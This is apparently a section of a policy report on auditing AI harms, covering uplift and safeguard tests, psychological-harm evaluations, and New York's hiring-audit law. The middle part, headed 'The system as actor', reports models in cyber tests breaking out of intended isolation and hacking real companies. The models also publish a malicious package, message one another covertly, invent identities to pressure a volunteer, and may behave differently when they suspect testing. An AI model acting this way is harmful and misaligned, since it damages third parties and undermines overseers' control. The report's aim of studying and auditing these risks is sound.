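Capability tests also don't measure how much a model would help a criminal. A model might solve a hard exercise alone and still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. *Uplift studies* address this by comparing how people perform with and without the model. In biology, researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they ask for a written plan or set a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups may use books and the web, but only one gets the model. Graders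 who don't know which group a volunteer was in then score the work.

If 20 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by half. In groups of ten, the same proportions would be two successes against three, a difference that could easily be chance. This design suits California's SB 53, which excludes help that people could get from other public sources, because the group without the model shows what those sources provide. But volunteers have less time and determination than a real attacker, and the harmless task may be easier than the dangerous one. There is also no agreement on how much uplift makes a model too dangerous to sell.

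A *safeguard test* measures whether a product's protections would stop someone from using the capability. Testers may attack the protections directly, as red-teamers do, or run them on records of past misbehaviour. Anthropic used past records in its September 2026 assessment, which covered three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in one of its coding products would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed the most serious one.

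Three known cases are a small sample, and the company had already studied them when it ran the check. None of them involved anyone disguising a request to get past the filters, as a criminal would. The results are decent evidence that the public product would have stopped these particular attacks, but weak evidence about whether it would stop a future attacker.

A dispute over California's SB 53 shows how hard it can be to say whether a model has passed. The law relies on developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trusting the companies' expertise while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. In early 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believes it complied. The company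 says a statement in the model's safety report clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks.

More testing of the model would not settle that disagreement, because the disagreement is about what OpenAI had promised. If an auditor accepted OpenAI's reading, the company would in effect be interpreting its own pass mark after the test. If the auditor chose a stricter reading, OpenAI could fairly object that nobody had told it about that criterion in advance.

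### The system as actor

In 2026 some of these capability tests themselves caused harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI was running in July on machines it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

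The hardest tasks seem to have driven much of this. The models had found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they mentioned came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The break-in gained them nothing, because most already had answers the grading software would have accepted.

OpenAI had two more warnings after staff noticed the agent on the internet in May. On 27 June, according to the company's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, the company found that the models had taken control of an internal software service. It repaired the damage and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet the next day.

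OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July it reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and in September it added a fourth, from January 2026. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four cases Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner had left a connection open.

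The models differed in what they did once they reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the library removed it. An internal research model broke into a company's application and then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. That may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode from various points.

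Anthropic's explanation changed within weeks. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had said they believed their surroundings were simulated. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. One piece of evidence was that Mythos 5 still attacked when the record was edited to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when this was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it said. An auditor who had accepted the July explanation would have looked for the fault mainly in the test environment.

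The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

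These figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later runs picked up instructions and accounts that an earlier one had left online. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible to complete in the intended way.

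Other developers have had similar incidents. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and *The Indian Express* reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These developers train their models in different ways, so the problem probably isn't specific to one company's methods. It is less clear how often this happens outside such tests, where someone has told the model to attack something and switched off the usual filters.

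An auditor can measure this behaviour by giving a model chances to overstep and counting how often it does. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Another test used a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer for running a model safely. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

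Both tests suggest a real improvement over Mythos 5. They measure different things, so they don't show that the rate fell from 30% to 3.1% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Both figures may also be higher or lower than the rate in real use, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

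No standard specifies an acceptable rate of violations. At 3.1%, a thousand scenarios like those in the sandbox test would produce about 31 violations. That might be tolerable if each involved reading a harmless file and a monitor stopped the model straight away, but not if one of them exposed a hospital's records. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. To check that rating, an auditor would need to know how often the model oversteps, what it can access in practice and what would stop it.

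### Which audit would have found the fault

Two things went wrong when Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The test machine should not have had an internet connection, and the model used the connection to attack.

An audit of the model alone would probably have missed both. Anthropic audited the model before release and had no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted area. An outside auditor who repeated the company's tests would presumably have got the same reassuring results. An auditor free to design new tests might have found the tendency, but would have needed to think of this unusual combination.

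A conventional security audit could easily have missed the connection too. The test ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so an auditor concerned with theft had little reason to look there. ETSI's standard requires separate, restricted environments for development and model tuning, specifically to keep non-public training data inside them, but the provision doesn't mention testing environments.

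An audit of Anthropic's testing operation, including its outside partner, would have had the best chance of finding the problem. The auditor could have tested the claim that the machine had no internet access by trying to load an outside web page from it. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, so an auditor who read the right transcripts that spring could have found the partner's mistake before Mythos 5 encountered it. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and future auditors can check partners against them.

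Closing the connection would have prevented the attack but left the model just as reckless. The same check would have been little use in the other incidents. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but its models got around the block by exploiting previously unknown flaws. An auditor would have done better to ask why OpenAI staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI allowed the internet access deliberately. An auditor who compared the machines with their specification would therefore have found nothing wrong. The fault lay in the decision to allow the access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

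## Psychological harm to the people who use AI systems

For audit purposes, psychological harm is a serious worsening of a user's mental state, judgement or behaviour to which the AI system's conduct materially contributed. Auditors usually see only the conversation that came before the harm, and most tests measure only the system's conduct. A test can show that a chatbot agreed with a user that the neighbours were spying on him, but not that anyone became more ill as a result.

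Brundage and colleagues classify this kind of harm under "emergent social phenomena", a category that the California and New York frontier laws omit. The gravest form is encouraging self-harm, which includes helping with a farewell note as well as urging the act. A chatbot can also reinforce delusions. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the chatbot agrees that the neighbours are watching, the user feels understood and shares more elaborate suspicions, and the chatbot agrees with those too. Another form is emotional dependence, an attachment to the chatbot that displaces the user's relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

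Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement, as when a chatbot tells a user who wants to log off that it will be lonely. Persuading people by open argument is not manipulation, though a system that is good at one may be good at the other. Children can suffer any of these harms, but lawmakers list children separately because they need more protection, including from conduct that many adults would accept, such as simulated romance.

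### Why it is harder to audit than security

Psychological harm often builds up over many messages that each look acceptable, whereas a request for working ransomware is dangerous from the first message. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But 404 Media reports that when researchers simulated a delusional user, the safer models became more cautious as the chat went on. An auditor therefore can't infer how a chatbot behaves at message 200 from how it behaves at message 2.

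The harm also depends on who is asking. If a user asks whether a door handle is contaminated, "no, you're fine" is normally a kind and correct answer. For someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), each such answer brings brief relief but makes the next request more likely, which keeps the disorder going. An auditor who grades replies without knowing about the user will miss this difference.

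Psychological harm can also have causes outside the system. A user in crisis may have been ill, bereaved or bullied long before opening the chatbot, and lonely people may use chatbots more than others do. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. Courts can spend years deciding what contributed to a single death. An auditor can't do that for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and has to assess instead whether the chatbot behaves in ways that tend to make vulnerable people's condition worse.

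### Simulated and replayed conversations

The most common method is to have one AI model play a troubled user and talk to the chatbot under test. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. Each of the 30 characters talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model then scored the replies on 13 dimensions of risk that three psychiatrists had selected. Scores from two judge models correlated at 0.9, and the judging method separated conversations of known high and low risk almost perfectly.

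The chatbots showed concerning behaviour most often when the simulated user had psychosis or mania and least often when the user had OCD, and this behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on. Newer chatbots did better than older ones, except for the Grok models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score, but it also simulated the users, so its score came from conversations with a copy of itself. An auditor would want to repeat the test with a different model simulating the users.

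Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one harm may increase another, though this effect appears secondary in their data. A single scale running from therapeutic to concerning behaviour accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, while a second, separating dependence and reassurance from overt harm, accounted for under 9%. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete example. The model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk, contrary to clinical best practice. A test that only counted harmful statements might score this withdrawal as safe.

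The non-profit Transluce ran a much larger simulation, described in Axios' *Study* (2026), covering dozens of models, 14 behaviours and more than 50,000 conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. The leading models were far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most still helped too readily with farewell notes or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the material, so a test that only checks for a hotline number would pass them.

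Clinicians can design the tests as well as check them. The company Mpathic ran clinician-led tests on six major models, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

Researchers can also replay real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model was given 589 conversation histories, each ending at a certain message, and wrote the next reply. Every model showed less delusional, sycophantic and harm-facilitating behaviour than appeared in the original transcripts.

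That may not be progress, because GPT-4o also did much better on the replay, although it had produced most of the original conversations. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly. The replay also lacked features of the original product, such as memory of earlier chats, so it may understate the risk in real use. This gives auditors a strong reason to test the whole product and not just the model. Moore and colleagues caution that a good score is not evidence of clinical safety.

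### What companies can see in their own data

Only the company that runs an AI system can see how often users have sensitive conversations with it. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT and test results for an updated GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Desired replies in automated tests, previous GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
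|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's February 2026 update put weekly users at more than 900 million but did not revise the shares. If those shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week would be having conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have got help, so this figure is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. The three groups also overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), the company released its first report on teenagers' use in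 October 2026.

Such small shares are sensitive to errors in detection. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, and a detector flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the company would report a share of 0.23% instead of 0.15%. An auditor would need to know the detector's error rates before relying on the published figure or comparing it with another company's.

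OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of ordinary replies to suicidal users are bad. The automated scores rose more than the clinicians' ratings did, but the two used different older models for comparison. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people answered by tossing coins.

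### Experiments on people

A randomised trial can measure how an AI system affects its users. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the trial. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end.

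However, the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have made them use it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could compare different kinds of use but not use with non-use. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers expose suicidal people to a chatbot they suspected was harmful, so trials can't replace simulations for studying the most serious harms.

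Persuasion is easier to study, because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. As in an uplift study, they can compare two randomly assigned groups, one whose chatbot argues for a position and one whose chatbot discusses something else. If opinion moved 12 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and 2 in the second, the arguments would account for about 10 points. Such a result would show that the chatbot can change opinions, which somebody could use to manipulate people, but it would not show that chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use.

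To test for manipulation, researchers would have to study covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slips its view into conversations the user started for another reason. An auditor can't infer how strong covert persuasion is from an experiment in which the chatbot argues openly and presents its whole case at once. An experiment on political opinions would also be weak evidence about what a chatbot could do to a user who depends on it emotionally. Axios reports that Transluce may adapt its simulations to harmful manipulation and political persuasion, but a simulation can't measure how far a real person's opinion would move.

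### The rules that already ask for an assessment

California has gone furthest, with a 2025 law, SB 243, that requires companion chatbots (those that can meet a user's social needs) to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). An earlier version of the bill also required regular independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. A related bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. One version included audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

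On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires audits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law commemorates Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies from July 2027 to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. They include severe psychological harm that is reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child".

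The reasonable child standard is hard to reconcile with the research on vulnerable users. A reply may do no harm to a typical 15-year-old and a lot of harm to one with psychosis, and a company could argue that the law considers only the effect on the typical child. This argument is weaker for suicide and self-harm, because the law also covers foreseeable physical harm and does not limit that to a reasonable child.

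The first independent audits are due by January 2029, with another every two years. Companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor must report whether the company has set up policies to comply with the law and followed them, and must describe how the company tested its protections. The full report stays confidential, but the company must publish a summary.

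Legislators weakened the audit provisions of SB 1119 before passing it. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July would have required annual audits and had the Attorney General write professional standards for auditors. Neither provision is in the final law. The law contains two alternative audit sections, and the choice between them depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027. If it doesn't, SB 1119's own rules apply, which require auditors to follow "professional auditing standards" without identifying any.

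The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Neither ban itself requires an audit. The EU's Code of Practice does require an assessment of manipulation, but it focuses on large populations, so it would not cover one lonely adult's dependence on a chatbot.

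### Whether an audit can do without a pass mark

Developers already treat psychological harm as a safety problem. OpenAI, for example, has added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for its new models. The harm also seems to depend partly on decisions that an auditor can trace, and not only on users' circumstances. OpenAI estimates that a single update reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. A safety audit that covers hypothetical attacks should arguably also cover these replies, which the company measures and can change.

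The main objection is that nobody can justify a pass mark. For example, it is unclear whether a chatbot should pass if it gives an undesired reply in 9% of very hard conversations, when clinicians disagree about a quarter of the replies. A strict limit could also push developers towards chatbots that end the conversation as soon as a user mentions suicide. A harm rate also leaves out the people the chatbot helped, some of whom had nobody else to talk to. The objection seems right about a single overall score, because an auditor can report one but would have to set the pass mark arbitrarily.

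An auditor can check many of a company's duties to its users without a score, though, such as whether the company has a crisis protocol, whether it estimates users' ages, and whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system. SB 1119 consists largely of duties like these. For example, unless a parent changes the settings, a child's session must end after an hour and the day's total may not exceed two hours. An auditor can test these limits by timing sessions on a child's account. Other parts of the law require judgement, such as the duty to take reasonable measures against flattery that is "disproportionate to the context".

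A company can also have a process that doesn't work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing conversations it had to review. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media gave the product that rating in October 2026 after finding failures in five areas. Chakarian covered a report that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents. An auditor who had only confirmed that the alert feature existed would have missed this failure. An auditor can assess process duties without a pass mark for the chatbot's overall effect on mental health, but has to check that each process works, as in a Type 2 SOC 2 report.

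### A crisis alert as an auditable criterion

SB 1119 requires a company to act when it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of a child attempting suicide or self-harm. The company must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this would not put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. The text therefore allows a company to offer the helpline without alerting a parent, although Lecher describes the requirement as a duty to alert parents.

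An auditor could go through the company's records for the past six months and check what it did after each such determination, and how quickly. This would not be enough, because the duty begins only when the company "determines" that there is a threat. A company whose software never recognised one would have a perfect record. A usable criterion therefore has to cover detection as well as response. For example:

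*On a child's account linked to a parent's, the product recognises conversations that independent clinicians agree show a credible and imminent threat. Within the time set in the company's own protocol, it notifies the parent or connects the child to a helpline.*

To test this, clinicians might write 150 conversations in which users either state the danger openly or reveal it gradually over 40 messages. A second group of clinicians would rate them without seeing the first group's labels, and the auditor would keep 100 on which everyone agreed. The auditor would run these on the live product, with its memory and filters switched on, and record whether and when each alert or helpline connection arrived. Clinicians would also read a privacy-protected sample of real conversations that the software had not flagged, in case the invented ones were too easy.

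If the product recognised all 100, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 3% of conversations like these. If it recognised 88, the auditor would report and describe the 12 misses. The law doesn't set a pass mark, so a regulator would have to set one, or the company would have to commit to one in advance. Some failures can be judged without a pass mark, such as when the company recognised a threat and did nothing about it. The auditor should also include harmless conversations, such as a pupil asking for help with an essay on suicide in *Hamlet*, and count the false alarms, because an unnecessary message to a violent parent could put a child in danger.

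## Economic harm, from a wrong decision to lost jobs

Economic harms differ in how easily an auditor can trace them to one system. *Direct loss* is money or property that a user or third party loses because of something a system did, such as when an AI agent deletes a firm's accounts or a system helps someone commit fraud. *Unfair denial* is a wrongful refusal of work, credit or services. A screening tool may wrongly reject a job applicant, for example, and the health-care algorithm directed extra care away from Black patients. *Economy-wide effects* include job losses across an occupation, which chatbots may cause among call-centre workers, and the concentration of market power in a few firms.

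To compare these cases, an auditor can ask what would have happened if one system had behaved differently. The firm would still have its accounts. The applicant might have got an interview, though a recruiter could still have turned her down afterwards. But if one developer had refused to sell its chatbot to call centres, the call centres would probably have bought a rival's and cut about as many jobs.

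### Direct loss and what insurers charge for it

Brundage and colleagues give the permanent deletion of critical files as an example of unintended behaviour. This is about the easiest economic harm to trace. Suppose a bookkeeping agent, told to tidy a client's folders, deletes three years of invoices. The logs should record the command, the time and the model version. An auditor can repeat the task on copies of the folders and count how often the agent deletes the invoices again. The client may share the blame for granting too much access or keeping no backup, and the auditor can check both.

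Losses from fraud are harder to trace to an AI system because a criminal's actions come between the two. Investigators may never learn which tool produced a forged invoice. If they do, they still have to ask whether the criminal could have committed the fraud without it.

To set a premium, insurers first estimate how often a loss happens and how much it costs. If 2% of customers lose an average of $50,000 a year to agent errors, the expected annual loss is $1,000 per customer, and the insurer adds a margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty. For new AI products, the 2% is mostly a guess. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. They argue that audits would supply the missing data and let insurers offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. An underwriting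 standard from AIUC, which employs two of the paper's authors, already takes audit status into account.

An insurer's losses are harder to estimate when its customers share a model. With 1,000 customers whose losses are independent, the insurer in this example expects about 20 claims a year, or $1 million. If all of them use the same model and an update makes it delete files, 1,000 claims could arrive together, at a cost of $50 million. The insurer therefore needs to know about the model as well as each customer's precautions.

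A premium also reflects only the losses a policy covers and someone claims for. People rejected by a screening tool often don't know they have anything to claim for.

### New York's audit law and the impact ratio

New York City has tried to address unfair denial by requiring audits. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and effective from July 2023, was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

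The main figure in these audits is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.3, so the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

Under the federal *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This tool would have had to advance 40 women to reach 0.8. However, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio may have a lawful explanation if the tool measures something the job requires.

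Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.6 can post the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results and vendors to improve their products.

### Why so few employers posted an audit

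For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report, although more than 98% of them use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening, according to an industry report.

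These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers only some uses of such software. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two shops buy the same program for ranking résumés. The shop that interviews whoever ranks highest needs an audit, but the one that tells its recruiters to give the ranking slightly less weight than work experience doesn't.

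Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. As a result, the public can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or is outside it, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance." The employer may not use a tool the law covers, or it may have commissioned an audit and decided that publishing the results was too risky.

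That last possibility is plausible, because published ratios can help people who want to sue. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Some employers stopped using the tools instead, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The law may therefore have changed more behaviour than the number of audits suggests, though not necessarily for the better, because employers don't have to publish audits of the human recruiters who replace a tool.

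California has since chosen a much wider definition. Its civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", as Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025) explains. That definition would cover both shops. The rules don't require an audit, but they make bias testing, or the lack of it, potential evidence when an applicant alleges discrimination, so an employer has a reason to test its tool even if it never publishes the results.

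The New York law also puts the duty on employers, although vendors usually hold the model and training data that an auditor would need. The city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. However, in a case against Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, a federal judge ruled that the company can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening its customers would otherwise do themselves. Dunham (2026) reports the ruling in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

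### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. The review called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

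The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working hotline might not have helped much, because applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting carries out audits under the law, describe the department's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said it lacked resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations. Without those steps, the department can't know how widespread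 non-compliance is.

The department has since gained staff, money and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). More inspectors should catch more bad audits, but they can't do much about the shop that gives its ranking slightly less weight than experience, because the definition doesn't cover it.

### What a good ratio can hide

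Wright and colleagues collected 386 published impact ratios from 13 distinct reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their 116 audits. The two findings are compatible because the reports in the first sample averaged about 30 ratios each, so a 4% rate of low ratios means roughly one per report.

Many of the ratios are uncertain because 83% of the audits had some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* more applicants were unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if none of them advanced, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if all of them did. For example, if 40 of 100 known applicants advanced and 50 were unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the top group's rate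 was 50%, the reported ratio would be 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check this way might be below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors also applied the rules in different ways. The top group's ratio should be exactly 1 and every other group's should be lower, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. In at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't measure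 how the tool treats people. A pass mark would not have fixed these procedural failures.

For tools that give scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for women is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

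The law also lets auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The tool advances 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 20 Black and 40 white applicants for the finance jobs. In total, 80 of 200 applications from each group advance, so the pooled ratio is 1, even though the ratio for Black applicants in finance alone is 0.5.

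*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms and calculated results separately for each position. Of the applications from Black candidates, 25.87% went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black candidates under US standards. The equivalent figure for Asian candidates was 14.74%. These percentages don't measure how many people were wrongly rejected. Dunham reports that about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the algorithms had advanced these candidates at the same rate as the most favoured group.

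An audit can also miss disparities at individual stages of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. If everyone else was a man, the impact ratio was about 0.93. The researchers argue that an audit on the New York model would have stopped at this overall comparison. When they followed candidates through the whole process, they found five disparities, including impact ratios of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs.

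Asking for a ratio for each job, at the cut-off the employer actually uses, could correct the problems caused by pooling and the median. But small employers have very few applicants per job, so their ratios would vary widely by chance. If a shop interviews two of ten men and one of ten women, the ratio is 0.5, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1. Pooled data may be the only usable kind for such employers, provided the report shows how much of it came from the employer's own hiring.

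### A benchmark that may lose its official backing

The four-fifths rule comes from the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes even if it didn't intend them.

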